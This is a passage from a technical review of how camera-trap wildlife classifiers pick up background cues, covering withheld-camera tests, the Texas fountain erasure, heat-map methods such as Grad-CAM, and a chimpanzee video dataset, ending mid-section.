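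It is less clear that the variety of backgrounds helped, because more varied habitats would probably also have brought a wider range of individual animals, distances and lighting. When the researchers repeated the experiment with cropped images, F1 at unseen cameras in new levels rose from 0.62 with one training level to 0.73 with four, a gain of 0.11 compared with 0.14 for whole images. If the extra levels had helped only by varying the scenery, cropping should have removed most of the gain. Norman and colleagues attribute the remaining gain to background differences that cropping doesn't eliminate, but a wider range of animals in training would produce it too.

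A result from Guam also suggests that the animals in the training data matter. *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop* (Alsini, 2026), a review of 201 studies, describes a test of two existing video classifiers on the island's deer and pigs. The one from Africa, trained on tropical backgrounds, got 39 to 67 percent right. The other got 78 to 84 percent right on the same videos, having trained in temperate regions on roe deer and wild boar, which look like Guam's animals.

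Adding cameras can even create a background cue, as the Swiss heron results seem to show. One of the 23 cameras took nearly half of the daytime pictures with herons (1,545 of 3,177) but only about 5 percent of those without. A model can learn to use this difference if it trains on all 23 cameras, but not if it trains on this one alone. Burkard and colleagues also repeated the heron pictures until they were as common as the others, which raised the odds that a training picture from this camera contained a heron to roughly ten to one. The classifier trained on all the cameras detected herons in 60 percent of this camera's heron-free test pictures, compared with 4 percent for the classifier trained on this camera alone. At the other cameras, the all-camera classifier gave few false alarms but missed nearly half of the herons.

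We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned to associate herons with one stretch of stream, though nobody has confirmed that explanation by altering the backgrounds. A detector trained on the same cameras, with boxes around the herons, gave false alarms in only 6 percent of that camera's heron-free pictures. Using more cameras should weaken a background cue if the species are spread fairly evenly among them, but here the species were not.

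### Animals the detector missed

Cropping made a larger difference in Borneo than adding disturbance levels to the training data did. With four levels in training, F1 at unseen cameras in new levels was 0.41 for whole images and 0.73 for crops. To make the crops, the researchers ran each image through MegaDetector and kept the highest-confidence box.

MegaDetector found nothing in some of the pictures that people had labelled as containing an animal. Most of these were detector errors, especially when an animal was entering or leaving the frame and only a leg or tail was visible. The researchers left these pictures out of the main comparison for both crops and whole images, so the 0.73 covers only animals that the detector found. When they put the missed pictures back into the test set, accuracy fell by 5 percent for the network using crops, which could not classify them, and by 1 percent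 for the network using whole images.

The missing 5 percent is small next to the improvement from cropping, and when the detector misses an animal in one picture, it may find it in another frame of the same burst. But the losses probably aren't spread evenly, because an animal that tends to cross the edge of the frame or stand behind leaves will be missed more often than one that stops in the open. The researchers also removed the empty pictures beforehand, so none of these scores include false alarms from moving vegetation, which a working system would have to deal with.

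### How a classifier can produce a false decline

Norman and colleagues were particularly concerned about monitoring a forest while it changes. Suppose a classifier trained in intact forest recognizes 90 percent of the pictures of a small deer there. The cameras take 200 pictures of the deer in a year, and the classifier finds 180. Loggers then open up the forest, and against the new background the classifier recognizes only 60 percent. If the deer are as common and as active as before, the cameras take another 200 pictures, but the classifier finds 120, so the records show a false decline of one third. The records could also overcount the deer if the classifier started to mistake other animals for them in open scrub.

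Checking the classifier in the first year would not reveal the problem, because the forest would still look like the training pictures. The false decline would also be easy to believe, because it starts when the logging does and ecologists expect logging to harm forest animals. Comparing logged and unlogged forest at a single point in time can produce a similar false difference if the classifier works better in one of them.

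Ecologists can correct for a classifier's mistakes if they know how often it makes them. Tabak and colleagues proposed using error rates from a model's validation in the statistical models that estimate where a species lives. This works only if the error rates hold at the sites being studied, and those from a random split probably won't. Even recall can vary from place to place. Burkard and colleagues' one-camera classifier had a recall of 0.82 at that camera and 0.51 at the others, though they describe recall as intrinsic to a model because, unlike precision, it doesn't depend on how common the species is.

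Norman and colleagues recommend retraining a classifier when the habitat changes, or training it from the start on the full range of habitats where it may be used. They also advise planning surveys so that the cameras cover each broad type of background. They did not measure how much their classifier would distort an estimate of animal numbers, and left that for future work.

### How often ecologists now withhold cameras

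Schneider and colleagues wanted every ecological paper that uses such models to report tests at both familiar and unseen locations, but many still don't. Alsini read 201 journal articles published between 2020 and August 2026 and recorded the most demanding test in each. That test withheld whole sites in 61 articles and cameras within a site in nine, together 35 percent. Another 39 articles tested on a different dataset, which usually also means unseen cameras, and including them would bring the total to 54 percent. Fifteen tested only on a later period, 61 used only a random split, and 16 reported no such test.

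The review gives yearly figures for all tests that go beyond the training data, but not for withheld cameras specifically. Between 51 and 80 percent of papers included such a test each year, with no upward trend through 2025 and 2026. These tests were about as common for deployed systems (42 of 70) as in studies that used only archived pictures. Alsini searched one database, left out conference papers, and screened and coded the studies alone, so the exact percentages could shift. Because computer scientists often publish at conferences, the figures describe ecologists' journals better than the whole field.

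Alsini's table mislabels the Borneo study's F1 of 0.77 for cropped images as performance within the training data. Norman and colleagues obtained that score at withheld cameras, and the score at familiar cameras was 0.87.

Some recent papers split their data more carefully but don't withhold cameras in every test. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), on wildlife in the United Kingdom, warns against shuffling individual pictures and keeps related ones together. It uses similarity measures that include, for some pictures, whether the same camera took them within the same ten minutes. This window keeps bursts together, but on its own it still allows pictures from one camera to appear in both the training and test sets.

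Other studies withhold an entire region. *Two-Stage Wildlife Event Classification for Edge Deployment*, from February 2026, describes a puma classifier trained on cropped images from New Mexico that did well in California, where the backgrounds and camera hardware differed. This is a harder test than withholding a few cameras in New Mexico. But California is a single outside region, as Saskatchewan was for MLWIC2, and the paper acknowledges that performance could vary in habitats that differ more.

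## The Texas watering fountain: finding a false cue by erasing it

Researchers in the studies above suspected that backgrounds had caused many of the errors at new cameras, but none of them edited a picture to test whether a particular feature of the scene was responsible. Moallem, Pathirage and colleagues (2020) did so in *An explainable deep vision system for animal classification and detection*, which describes a system for sorting camera-trap pictures from a field that the Texas Parks and Wildlife Department runs. The system's first stage separates pictures with an animal from empty ones, and the second looks for birds.

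### Erasing the fountain

The team tried models trained on pictures from Snapshot Serengeti and iWildCam, and these labeled nearly every empty picture from Texas "animal". A model that labels nearly every picture "animal" has excellent sensitivity (another name for recall) but almost no specificity, which is the share of empty pictures that it labels "empty". Testing such a model only on pictures of animals would not reveal this failure.

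Moallem and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on a watering fountain in view of the camera. They digitally erased the fountain, left the rest of the scene unchanged, and ran the models again. The models then classified the pictures as empty.

Erasing the fountain gives better evidence than comparing familiar and unseen cameras, which differ in many ways at once. The camera, the day and the weather stayed the same, and so did the right answer, because a picture with no animal in it is empty with or without a fountain. The false alarms disappeared along with the fountain, which is direct evidence that the fountain was causing them.

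Moallem and colleagues don't say how many pictures they edited, so it is unclear how much of the failure the fountain explains. If they edited five false alarms, chosen at random, and all five switched to "empty", the fountain might still have caused only 55 percent of the false alarms, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Fifty out of fifty would raise that figure to 94 percent. The edits are convincing evidence that the fountain could fool these models, but weaker evidence that it caused nearly all their errors in Texas.

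Unlike the hillside that predicts coyotes, the fountain was presumably never in the models' training pictures, so they can't have learned that it goes with animals. More likely, they had learned to answer "animal" when something compact stands out from the vegetation. That rule would work well in a collection where the things that stand out are mostly animals, but it would fail when a camera is pointed at a piece of equipment. Some training cameras may also have stood near water, where animals gather, and the models may have learned to associate water with animals. Erasing the whole fountain can't distinguish between these explanations, but erasing only the water, or replacing the fountain with a boulder of the same size, might.

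### What else the edit may have changed

Inpainting means filling a hole in a picture with plausible content. The team used an Nvidia method described in *Image Inpainting for Irregular Holes Using Partial Convolutions* (2018). The user marks the region to remove. At each layer, the network computes new values from only the valid pixels nearby, scaling them up to compensate for the missing ones. It then marks every spot it could fill as valid, so the hole shrinks from layer to layer until it is gone.

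The filled-in area is invented, and many other fills would be equally plausible. The method fails on some sparse structures, such as the bars of a door, and works poorly on the largest holes. Erasing a fountain in front of a wire fence could leave a smear where the fence should be. The network also produces a whole new picture, not just a patch, and it was trained on images of 512 by 512 pixels. Unless the editor copies the original pixels back around the hole, the whole picture may change slightly, and shrinking a large photograph to fit the network would remove fine detail everywhere. If either happened, the models might have switched to "empty" partly because the picture had become smoother.

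Researchers who erase objects usually worry about the opposite problem, that some trace of the object remains. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), researchers cut the birds out of 1,000 pictures and filled the gaps in several ways. A standard classifier still named the bird correctly in 26.4 percent of the pictures after the researchers blurred it and 13.3 percent after they greyed it out. Inpainting removed considerably more of the evidence. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with pictures used to tell individual jaguars apart. Blanking out the jaguar left a jaguar-shaped hole, so the researchers filled it with generated jungle. They did this three times with different random seeds to see whether the result depended on the fill.

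The fountain result would be weaker if the edit removed something besides the fountain. Leftover traces matter less, because a remaining shadow or edge would have made the models more likely to keep reporting an animal, and they stopped.

One could address this by inpainting a patch of plain grass the same size as the fountain, leaving the fountain in place, and checking that the models still report an animal. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, ran controls of this sort on models that answer questions about pictures. They erased an object, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked the models whether the object was there. They then subtracted the error rate on a question about an unrelated absent object in the same edited picture, so that a model that tends to say yes would not look as if it relied on the scene. They also made placebo edits by inpainting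 plain background. In the two models they checked, these edits changed the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did. Their erasures weren't perfect either, since a detector still found the object in 20 of 100 edited pictures.

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, had already used erasure to test classifiers on a large collection of everyday photographs. If a picture shows a keyboard and a monitor, a good keyboard classifier should score it higher with only the monitor erased than with only the keyboard erased. They erased the objects in each photograph one at a time and counted how often this ordering failed. Averaged over 80 kinds of object, it failed for at least one other object in 34 percent of cases. Training on edited pictures, with a penalty for getting the order wrong, reduced this to 25 percent without lowering average precision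 on ordinary photographs. They only erased objects that covered less than 30 percent of the picture, because filling in larger gaps is unreliable.

### Whether withheld cameras would have revealed the fountain

Tests at unseen cameras were the main safeguard in the previous two sections, but they could easily have missed this failure. In the 2018 iWildCam challenge, which set the same task, Beery and colleagues scored the entries on an average of about 1,850 pictures from each of the 68 withheld cameras. If 70 percent of one camera's pictures were empty and a model labelled all of those as animals, its overall accuracy would have fallen by only about one percentage point, too little to notice among the challenge's labelling errors.

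Listing specificity for each camera separately would have made such a camera obvious if one of the 68 had something like a fountain in view, but no set of withheld cameras can include every object that people leave in fields. In Texas, the team discovered the problem by running the models on empty pictures from the site where they meant to use them, which takes little work. They then found the probable cause by erasing the fountain.

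### Shadows in the team's own models

Moallem and colleagues then trained their own models on the Texas pictures, but the first ones were sensitive to the background and to shadows in daytime pictures. Training on local data had made the fountain familiar, but other features of the scene could still mislead the models.

To fix this, they changed which empty pictures the models trained on, sampling them by time of capture. An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose birds visit mostly in the morning, and the training set has 400 bird pictures and 100 empty ones from eight in the morning, when shadows are long, and 100 bird pictures and 400 empty ones from two in the afternoon, when shadows are short. A model that ignores the birds and answers "animal" whenever the shadows are long will be right 80 percent of the time. If the training set instead has equal numbers of bird and empty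 pictures at each hour, with 400 of each at eight and 100 of each at two, the shadow rule is right only 50 percent of the time, and training no longer rewards it.

Camera traps stamp each picture with the time, so balancing the hours takes little extra work. It also addresses the cue before training, so nobody has to inspect the network. But it only works on cues that vary with the time of day. If birds perch on the fountain and rarely elsewhere, balancing the hours won't stop a model from learning that a dark shape on the rim is a bird. Clouds also weaken the match, since there are no long shadows at eight o'clock on an overcast day. To measure how much the sampling helped, a project could train the same network twice on equal numbers of empty pictures, drawn at random the first time and by hour the second.

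### Drift and the retraining index

Scenes also change after training ends. When the team ran the daytime model from 2017 on pictures from 2019, its specificity fell by 19.8 percentage points to 77.7 percent. It had been 97.5 percent, so in every 1,000 empty pictures the number of false alarms rose from 25 to 223, roughly ninefold. (A later section takes up the same problem across many cameras.)

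Moallem and colleagues built a check for whether the model needs retraining. The system averages the training pictures pixel by pixel to make a mean image. Animals fade from this image because they appear in a different place in each picture, while trunks, ground and fixed objects stay. The system then makes a second mean image from the new pictures and compares the two to calculate a single number, the retraining index. It retrains the model only if the index is above 0.1.

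The comparison needs no labels. Measuring specificity in 2019 required someone to establish which of that year's pictures were empty, whereas anyone can average pictures as they arrive. But the index measures how much the scene has changed, which is only loosely related to how many mistakes the model makes. A bumped camera or a cloudy month can shift the mean image a good deal even if the model still classifies the pictures correctly.

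The index can also miss changes that matter. If a measure averages brightness differences over the whole frame, a new object that covers 2 percent of the picture and differs from the old background by half the full brightness range adds only 0.01. A newly installed fountain could therefore cause a false alarm in every empty picture while such an index stayed far below 0.1. Averaging also hides changes that cancel out, as when half of the new pictures are brighter than before and half are darker. The threshold would need to be reset for other cameras, and a project relying on it would be wise to label a few dozen empty pictures each season anyway.

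### Empty twins

The team ran two checks on what their final model was responding to. In one, they paired each animal picture with an empty "twin", a nearly identical picture of the same scene without the animal. The model labelled 1,133 of 1,190 pictures correctly (95.2 percent).

Fixed cameras make this an unusually clean test. It resembles erasing the animal from a picture, but the version without the animal is a real photograph, so it has no invented fill or outline. A rule based on the background alone has to give both pictures in a pair the same label, and will be wrong about one of them. The final model scored 95 percent, so it was clearly responding to something that differs within the pairs, and the obvious candidate is the animal (or its shadow). The Serengeti and iWildCam models would have labeled both pictures "animal" because both contain the fountain, and would have been right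 about half the time.

A model could get this score and still rely partly on the background. Suppose it uses the animal in nine pairs out of ten and the background in the tenth, perhaps because the animal there is small or half hidden. It would be right about every picture in the nine pairs and half of those in the tenth, which also comes to 95 percent.

Most of the pictures were also not a fair test. By the paper's counts, at most 346 of the 1,190 could have come from the test set, and the others included pictures from the model's training, which it could get right partly by having memorized them. The model made 57 mistakes. If all of them were among 346 test-set pictures, its accuracy on those was 83.5 percent, and it could be lower if fewer than 346 came from the test set. The true figure is probably higher, but it can't be calculated from the published total.

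Moallem and colleagues also rely on hypothesis tests, and mistakenly treat a null hypothesis that the data did not reject as one that the data support. A test rejects a hypothesis when the data would be surprising if it were true, and weak data are seldom surprising under any hypothesis. If a classifier gets 18 of 20 pictures right, a test would reject neither a true accuracy of 95 percent nor one of 75 percent, though they cannot both be correct. A range of plausible values is more useful. For 1,133 out of 1,190, the 95 percent interval runs from about 94 to 96 percent if the pictures are independent, but they came from a few cameras in one field, so the correct interval is wider.

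### Pasted birds

For the other check, the team pasted birds into empty scenes. The model classified about 99 percent of the 1,702 composite pictures as containing an animal. Because only the bird was new, the team concluded that it had changed the model's classification.

Including training pictures is less of a concern here. At most 809 of the 1,702 pictures came from the test set, but even if all the misses were among those 809, the model would have flagged about 98 percent of them. Where the model had trained on the empty scene, it had learned to label that scene empty, so memorization would have made it less likely to flag the picture.

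The pasting itself is a bigger problem. A bird cut from another photograph may have a sharper edge than its surroundings, light from the wrong side, or no shadow on the ground, and a classifier can respond to any of these. Pasting in a bird-shaped piece of another empty picture would show how often the outline alone triggers the model. Comparing the 99 percent with the model's sensitivity to real birds in the same scenes would also help, since a higher score on the pasted birds would suggest that pasting makes them easier to detect.

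Even with perfect pasting, the test cannot distinguish a model that recognizes birds from one that reports anything new. If the models fooled by the fountain did treat any conspicuous object as an animal, they might well have passed the test at a site with no fountain. The table shows what three simple rules would produce in the Texas tests.

| Rule | Empty scene with fountain | Twins with fountain in view | Bird pasted into a plain empty scene |
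|---|---|---|---|
| Report anything that stands out | False alarm | Half right | Flagged |
| Go by the background only | Depends on the scene | Half right | Same answer as before |
| Report animals only | Correct | All right | Flagged |

The twin test can distinguish the intended rule from the rule about things that stand out only if an object that stands out is in view. Pasting buckets, rocks and feeders, all of which the model should ignore, into empty scenes would distinguish the two rules at any site.

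Other work with composites supports the worry. *Noise or Signal* (2020) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers moved an object from one picture into another. Detectors responded differently to the object depending on where it was placed, and it sometimes caused them to mislabel other things in the picture. In *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025), researchers placed 44 seals in each of 15 new settings. A detector missed the seal in only 42 of the 660 composites, but it missed nearly a third of the seals placed on a beach and virtually none in an office or a city. In some settings it also labelled clouds or studio equipment as seals. The overall miss rate hides the high rate on the beach and doesn't count these false detections.

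### The claim of site invariance

The twins and the pasted birds cannot establish Moallem and colleagues' conclusion that their model does not depend on the site. Both checks show that adding or removing an animal changes the model's answer, but only in scenes from the Texas field, many of which were in its training data. A model could pass both and still report an animal whenever an image contained an unfamiliar trough.

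The direct test is to withhold a site, and the team withheld none. They had eight sites and left five of them out of the daytime model, so the material for such a test may have been at hand, depending on how many usable daytime pictures the five had. Even five sites would have given a rough answer. If scores varied from site to site as much as the Alberta results suggest, with a standard deviation of about 15 points, an average over five would have a standard error of nearly 7 points. (Alberta's task, with 55 labels, was harder than separating animals from empty frames, so the real spread might be smaller.)

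The drift from 2017 to 2019 is also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. The 2017 model lost a fifth of its specificity in the same field because something about the empty scenes had changed. Retraining on newer pictures can restore a model's accuracy there by teaching it what the field looks like now, while leaving it just as dependent on how a field looks.

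## Senegal and Mozambique: heat maps of what the model used

The team in Texas could erase the fountain because they already suspected that the model relied on it. Most camera-trap scenes contain hundreds of plants, stones and shadows, and erasing them one at a time would take too long. Researchers often use heat maps to narrow the search. If the map highlights the bushes behind an antelope, the model may have relied on them.

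### How Grad-CAM works

The camera-trap studies below all used gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. The method works on convolutional networks, which pass a picture through many layers of small filters. Each filter in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the filter responds. For example, one feature map might have high values over stripes and another over palm leaves.

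Suppose a network labels a picture "nyala", a striped antelope. The software takes the network's raw score for nyala, y, and calculates its gradient with respect to each cell of each feature map, which is how fast the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all Z cells of feature map k, which gives that map a single weight:

wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

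Finally, it adds up the weighted feature maps cell by cell and sets any negative totals to zero:

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j))

The software stretches this grid to the size of the picture and lays it on top as colours. In VGG-16, an older standard network, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells.

*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can put heat in the wrong place. For example, a feature map might have two cells, one over an antelope and one over a bush, each with a value of 4. The gradient is +3 at the antelope and −1 at the bush, so the bush lowered the score. The average gradient is +1, and Grad-CAM gives both cells a heat of 4. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 12 and −4. The two methods give the same heat map for networks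 such as ResNet-50, which average each feature map into one number just before the final layer, because the gradient is then the same in every cell.

Selvaraju and colleagues also compared Grad-CAM with a more direct method, which covers patches of a picture and measures how much the model's score changes. Over 2,510 pictures, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation, an earlier method.

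### Two cameras in Senegal

In *Animal Localization in Camera-Trap Images with Complex Backgrounds* (2020), Singh, Lindshield and colleagues studied pictures from Niokolo-Koba National Park in Senegal, where bushes hide many of the animals and the light can change within minutes. They report that models trained on the Snapshot Serengeti or Caltech pictures did poorly there, and that Grad-CAM showed the models focusing on dense vegetation instead of the animals.

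The paper makes this point briefly in its introduction, without giving an accuracy figure, the number of heat maps or an example of one. The whole collection has 1,500 pictures from two cameras, and about a third show baboons. The abstract still presents the misplaced focus as the reason models fail against complex backgrounds.

The heat on the vegetation could also be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If an antelope is so well camouflaged that the filters barely respond to it, the network still gives some species the highest score, and the heat for that species falls elsewhere in the image. Software usually rescales each heat map so that its hottest point is 1, which makes faint evidence from a bush look as strong as clear evidence from a leopard. The animals in Senegal also differ from those in the training collections, so some of the errors may have come from unfamiliar species,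 as with the geese in Alberta.

Most of the paper is about locating the animal by comparing a picture with others from the same camera. Adding five empty pictures, taken in similar light, to stacks of 15 animal pictures raised the average overlap with the correct boxes from 55 to 65 percent. Singh and colleagues did not use these locations in a classifier, leaving that for later work, so they did not test whether removing the vegetation would have corrected the mistakes.

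### Porcupines and palms in Mozambique

In *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) used 111,467 pictures of the 20 most common species in their collection from Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique. They divided the pictures at random between training and testing, and a VGG-16 network classified 87.5 percent of the test pictures correctly. Accuracy by species ranged from 54.3 percent for reedbuck, an antelope, to 95.2 percent for civets.

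The researchers used Guided Grad-CAM to see which features the network used. This method multiplies each Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation, which picks out fine detail. It highlighted the white stripes of the nyala and the faces and tails of baboons. On impala, it highlighted black spots between the hind legs and belly that the human descriptions did not mention.

The team then took nine random pictures of each species and compared the highlighted features with the ones trained observers use. The average Dice coefficient, which measures overlap from 0 to 1, was 0.69. For two lists of five features each, that would mean between three and four in common. The team calls this comparison relatively informal, and four of the study's authors did the scoring.

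The researchers found the clearest background cues with a different method. For each species, they identified the five neurons in the last convolutional layer whose responses were most informative about whether a picture showed that species, then inspected the image patches that activated those neurons most. For porcupines, the top neuron responded to palm plants, which appeared in most of the porcupine training pictures, and the second responded to quills. A ResNet-50 trained on the same pictures also responded to palms. For reedbuck, one neuron's patches showed nearly the same background because a single camera had taken many of the reedbuck pictures.

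So the network had learned to detect palms, and palms predicted porcupines. But a neuron can carry information about a species without much effect on the final answer, and Miao and colleagues did not test this by removing the palms. The reedbuck result is also a reason for caution, because a cue from one camera should help on a random split, yet reedbuck had the lowest accuracy of all. Some of those errors came from the labels. When two species appeared together, the collection stored the picture twice with different labels, so the network could be right about only one copy. For example, an answer of "impala" was counted as an error for a picture with an impala in front and reedbuck as tiny dots in the distance.

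### Measuring the heat on the animal

In *A Lightweight Automatic Wildlife Recognition Model Design Method Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce reliance on the background and to measure the change. They had 4,638 pictures of six species from a reserve in Inner Mongolia. Their measure, the foreground ratio of the heat map (FRoH), is the total heat inside the box around the animal divided by the total for the whole picture.

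The researchers changed the training pictures in two ways. For image synthesis, they cut out animals, rotated and resized them, and pasted them onto random backgrounds. For background suppression, they blacked out a random rectangle outside the animal's bounding box. They also tried two simpler methods: repeating some of the pictures, and cutout, which blacks out a rectangle anywhere in the picture, sometimes over the animal.

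| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | FRoH |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.76% | 43.40% |
| Repeated pictures | 88.23% | 43.36% |
| Cutout | 89.03% | 43.83% |
| Background suppression | 90.13% | 43.57% |
| Image synthesis | 90.72% | 43.95% |
| Synthesis and suppression | 91.23% | 44.71% |

The combination did best on both measures, but the gains are small. The test set held about 1,390 pictures, so the rise in accuracy amounts to roughly 20 more pictures classified correctly. Simply repeating pictures lowered accuracy by slightly more than the combination raised it. Zhong and colleagues give no results from repeated training runs, which would show how much of these changes is due to chance. Even with the combination, more than half of the heat fell outside the boxes.

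Higher FRoH also doesn't reliably come with higher accuracy. Cutout raised FRoH more than background suppression did, but it lowered accuracy. On NACTI, a larger North American collection, the combined method raised FRoH from 46.48 to 49.35 percent, while accuracy barely changed, from 99.21 to 99.24 percent. Zhong and colleagues conclude that they reduced shortcut learning and improved generalization, but they describe only a 7:3 split of the pictures and no test on cameras withheld from training.

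An FRoH of 43 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how large the boxes are. If they cover 10 percent of the picture on average, the heat is strongly concentrated on the animals, but if they cover 40 percent, it is spread almost evenly. The score also depends on the size of the animal, because the heat map is made from a coarse grid. Zhong and colleagues used pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, for which ResNet-50's last grid has 14 by 14 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. If an animal exactly fills one cell and all the heat is in that cell, stretching the grid by linear interpolation spreads heat into the neighbouring cells and leaves only 56 percent in the box. For an animal that fills a square of four cells, 77 percent stays in the box. A small badger will score worse than a large deer even if the network does not use the background for either.

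Other researchers call this ratio the energy-based pointing game (*Explaining What Machines See*, 2025). *AIM* (2025) computes it with the object's outline instead of a box, so grass in the corners of the box doesn't count as part of the object.

### Scrambled weights and hidden cues

A heat map can highlight an animal even if it reveals little about the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and regenerated the heat maps. Because this destroys what a network has learned, a map that reflects that learning should change. Grad-CAM's maps changed, but those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. Some of these maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training.

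Miao and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, so the sharp stripes in their nyala heat map may come more from edges in the photograph than from anything the network learned. Their evidence about palms doesn't have this weakness, because it comes directly from the neurons' responses.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the scrambling test depends on the pictures and the task. When the researchers put several objects in each picture and trained the network to name one, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. Photos of an animal among bushes may be closer to this case, so the 2018 result is not enough to dismiss the Mozambique maps entirely.

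Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, later tested whether people can use such methods to discover a cue they don't already suspect. They trained networks to rely on a planted cue: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes to someone who knew to look for them, but were less effective for the blur. They also sometimes suggested that a normal network relied on a cue when it didn't. In an experiment with 200 people, none of the methods helped those who had not been told about possible cues. The study did not include Grad-CAM. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown cues after all.

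Like blur, some cues in camera-trap pictures have no particular location. If one camera gives its pictures a greenish tint, the tint covers the animal as well as the trees, so a network could identify the camera from the colour of an antelope's flank. The heat would then fall on the antelope. Each cell in the last layer also draws on a wide area of the picture, so heat over an animal can partly reflect the scenery around it.

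### Chosen examples and full test sets

Many papers print only a few heat maps. *RCAF-Net* (2026) compares a new detector for forest wildlife with an older one on four scenes. In one, the older model's heat falls mainly on snow, while the new model's falls on a roe deer. Such examples are easy to find even when neither model is better. Suppose two models each put their heat on the background in 30 percent of pictures, independently of each other. In a test set of 1,000, only the first model would do so in about 210 pictures, and only the second in about 210 others.

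In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to find harbor seals in drone images of Glacier Bay, Alaska. For 76 test pictures, they measured how much of the stronger heat in each heat map fell inside the boxes around the seals. The average was 68 percent with LayerCAM, 59 percent with HiResCAM and 49 percent with LIME, which varies patches of the picture and fits a simple model to the results. The detector and the pictures were the same each time, so the differences come from the heat-map methods. A researcher using only LIME might have worried far more that the detector relied on the ice than one using only LayerCAM.

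The ranking changes when the test is only whether the hottest point is inside a box. LIME then scores 92 percent and HiResCAM 70. The size of LIME's patches may explain part of its lead. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that a standard version of this test counts a hit if any part of the hottest patch touches the object, which favours methods with large patches. Picking one pixel at random from the patch removed most of LIME's advantage.

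Zhou and colleagues then altered the seals in the images. Masking a seal eliminated the detection in 97 percent of cases, and blurring it did so in 21 percent. This is better evidence that the detector relies on the seal than the heat maps are. But a detector that relies on both a seal and the ice around it would also fail when the seal is masked, so the masking doesn't rule out reliance on the background.

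### Outlines used for removal

Accurate outlines of animals have become much easier to produce, and some researchers now use them to remove the animal or its surroundings instead of scoring heat maps. In *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026) released outlines for about 457,000 images in 34 datasets. Their task is to match pictures of the same individual animal, not to name its species. They ran each model on the full picture, on the animal alone, and on versions with the animal's markings hidden, leaving only the background or the body's silhouette. The table shows how often DINOv3, a general-purpose image model, found the right individual.

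| Animals | Chance | Full picture | Animal only | Markings hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras | 3.0% | 82.1% | 81.6% | 3.2% |
| Lynx | 1.9% | 68.1% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| Saimaa seals | 0.7% | 46.6% | 24.4% | 39.1% |

For the zebras, the model needed little besides the stripes. For the seals, it did better on pictures without the markings than on pictures of the animal alone. Upadhyay and colleagues caution that a high score in the last column shows only that the cue is available, not that the model relied on it in the full picture. The drop in score from the full picture to the animal alone is better evidence of reliance, although the blank fill around the animal could also confuse a model.

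*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* compares two models with the same network design, one trained on wildlife and the other on general photographs. The wildlife model scored about half as well on backgrounds without jaguars as on jaguars alone, while the general model did slightly better on the backgrounds.

Heat maps are still useful for deciding what to remove. In the original Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, but it was only 82 percent accurate on new pictures. The heat maps highlighted faces and hair, so they suspected that the network was using gender. They confirmed this by counting the training pictures, where 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women, and by retraining. Accuracy rose to 90 percent after they added female doctors and male nurses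 while keeping the number of pictures in each class the same. The equivalent test for the porcupines in Mozambique would be to paint out the palms, or to add pictures of porcupines away from palms and retrain.

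## Wild chimpanzee videos: how much the background alone predicts

Moallem and colleagues tested a trained model on versions of their animal pictures without the animals. In *The PanAf-FGBG Dataset*, Brookes, Kukushkin and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on empty videos to measure how much the background alone reveals about what chimpanzees are doing. Ecologists track chimpanzee behaviour because changes in it can be an early sign that a population is in trouble.

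### Pairs of videos from 389 cameras

The dataset has 5,070 chimpanzee videos, each 15 seconds long, from 389 camera locations in six African countries. Brookes and colleagues paired each one with an empty video from the same camera, choosing the closest in time, usually within an hour. Volunteers had labelled the chimpanzee videos, and experts grouped their answers into 14 behaviours, such as travel and climbing. A video can have several labels, and each label applies to the whole video, even if the chimpanzee is in view for only three seconds.

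The researchers divided the videos into training and test sets in two ways: an overlapping split, where both sets come from the same cameras, and a disjoint split, where they come from different cameras. Each behaviour is about equally common in the two splits, which makes it easier to compare results on familiar and unseen cameras. But the researchers don't describe keeping videos from a single visit in the same set in the overlapping split, so some test videos may show the same chimpanzees still doing the same thing a few minutes after a training video.

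To train a background-only model, they gave each empty video the labels of its chimpanzee partner. An empty clearing might be labeled "climbing" because a chimpanzee climbed a tree there 40 minutes earlier. They then tested the model on the chimpanzee videos. Since the model was trained only on empty videos, its scores may understate how much the backgrounds reveal.

### What the empty videos predicted

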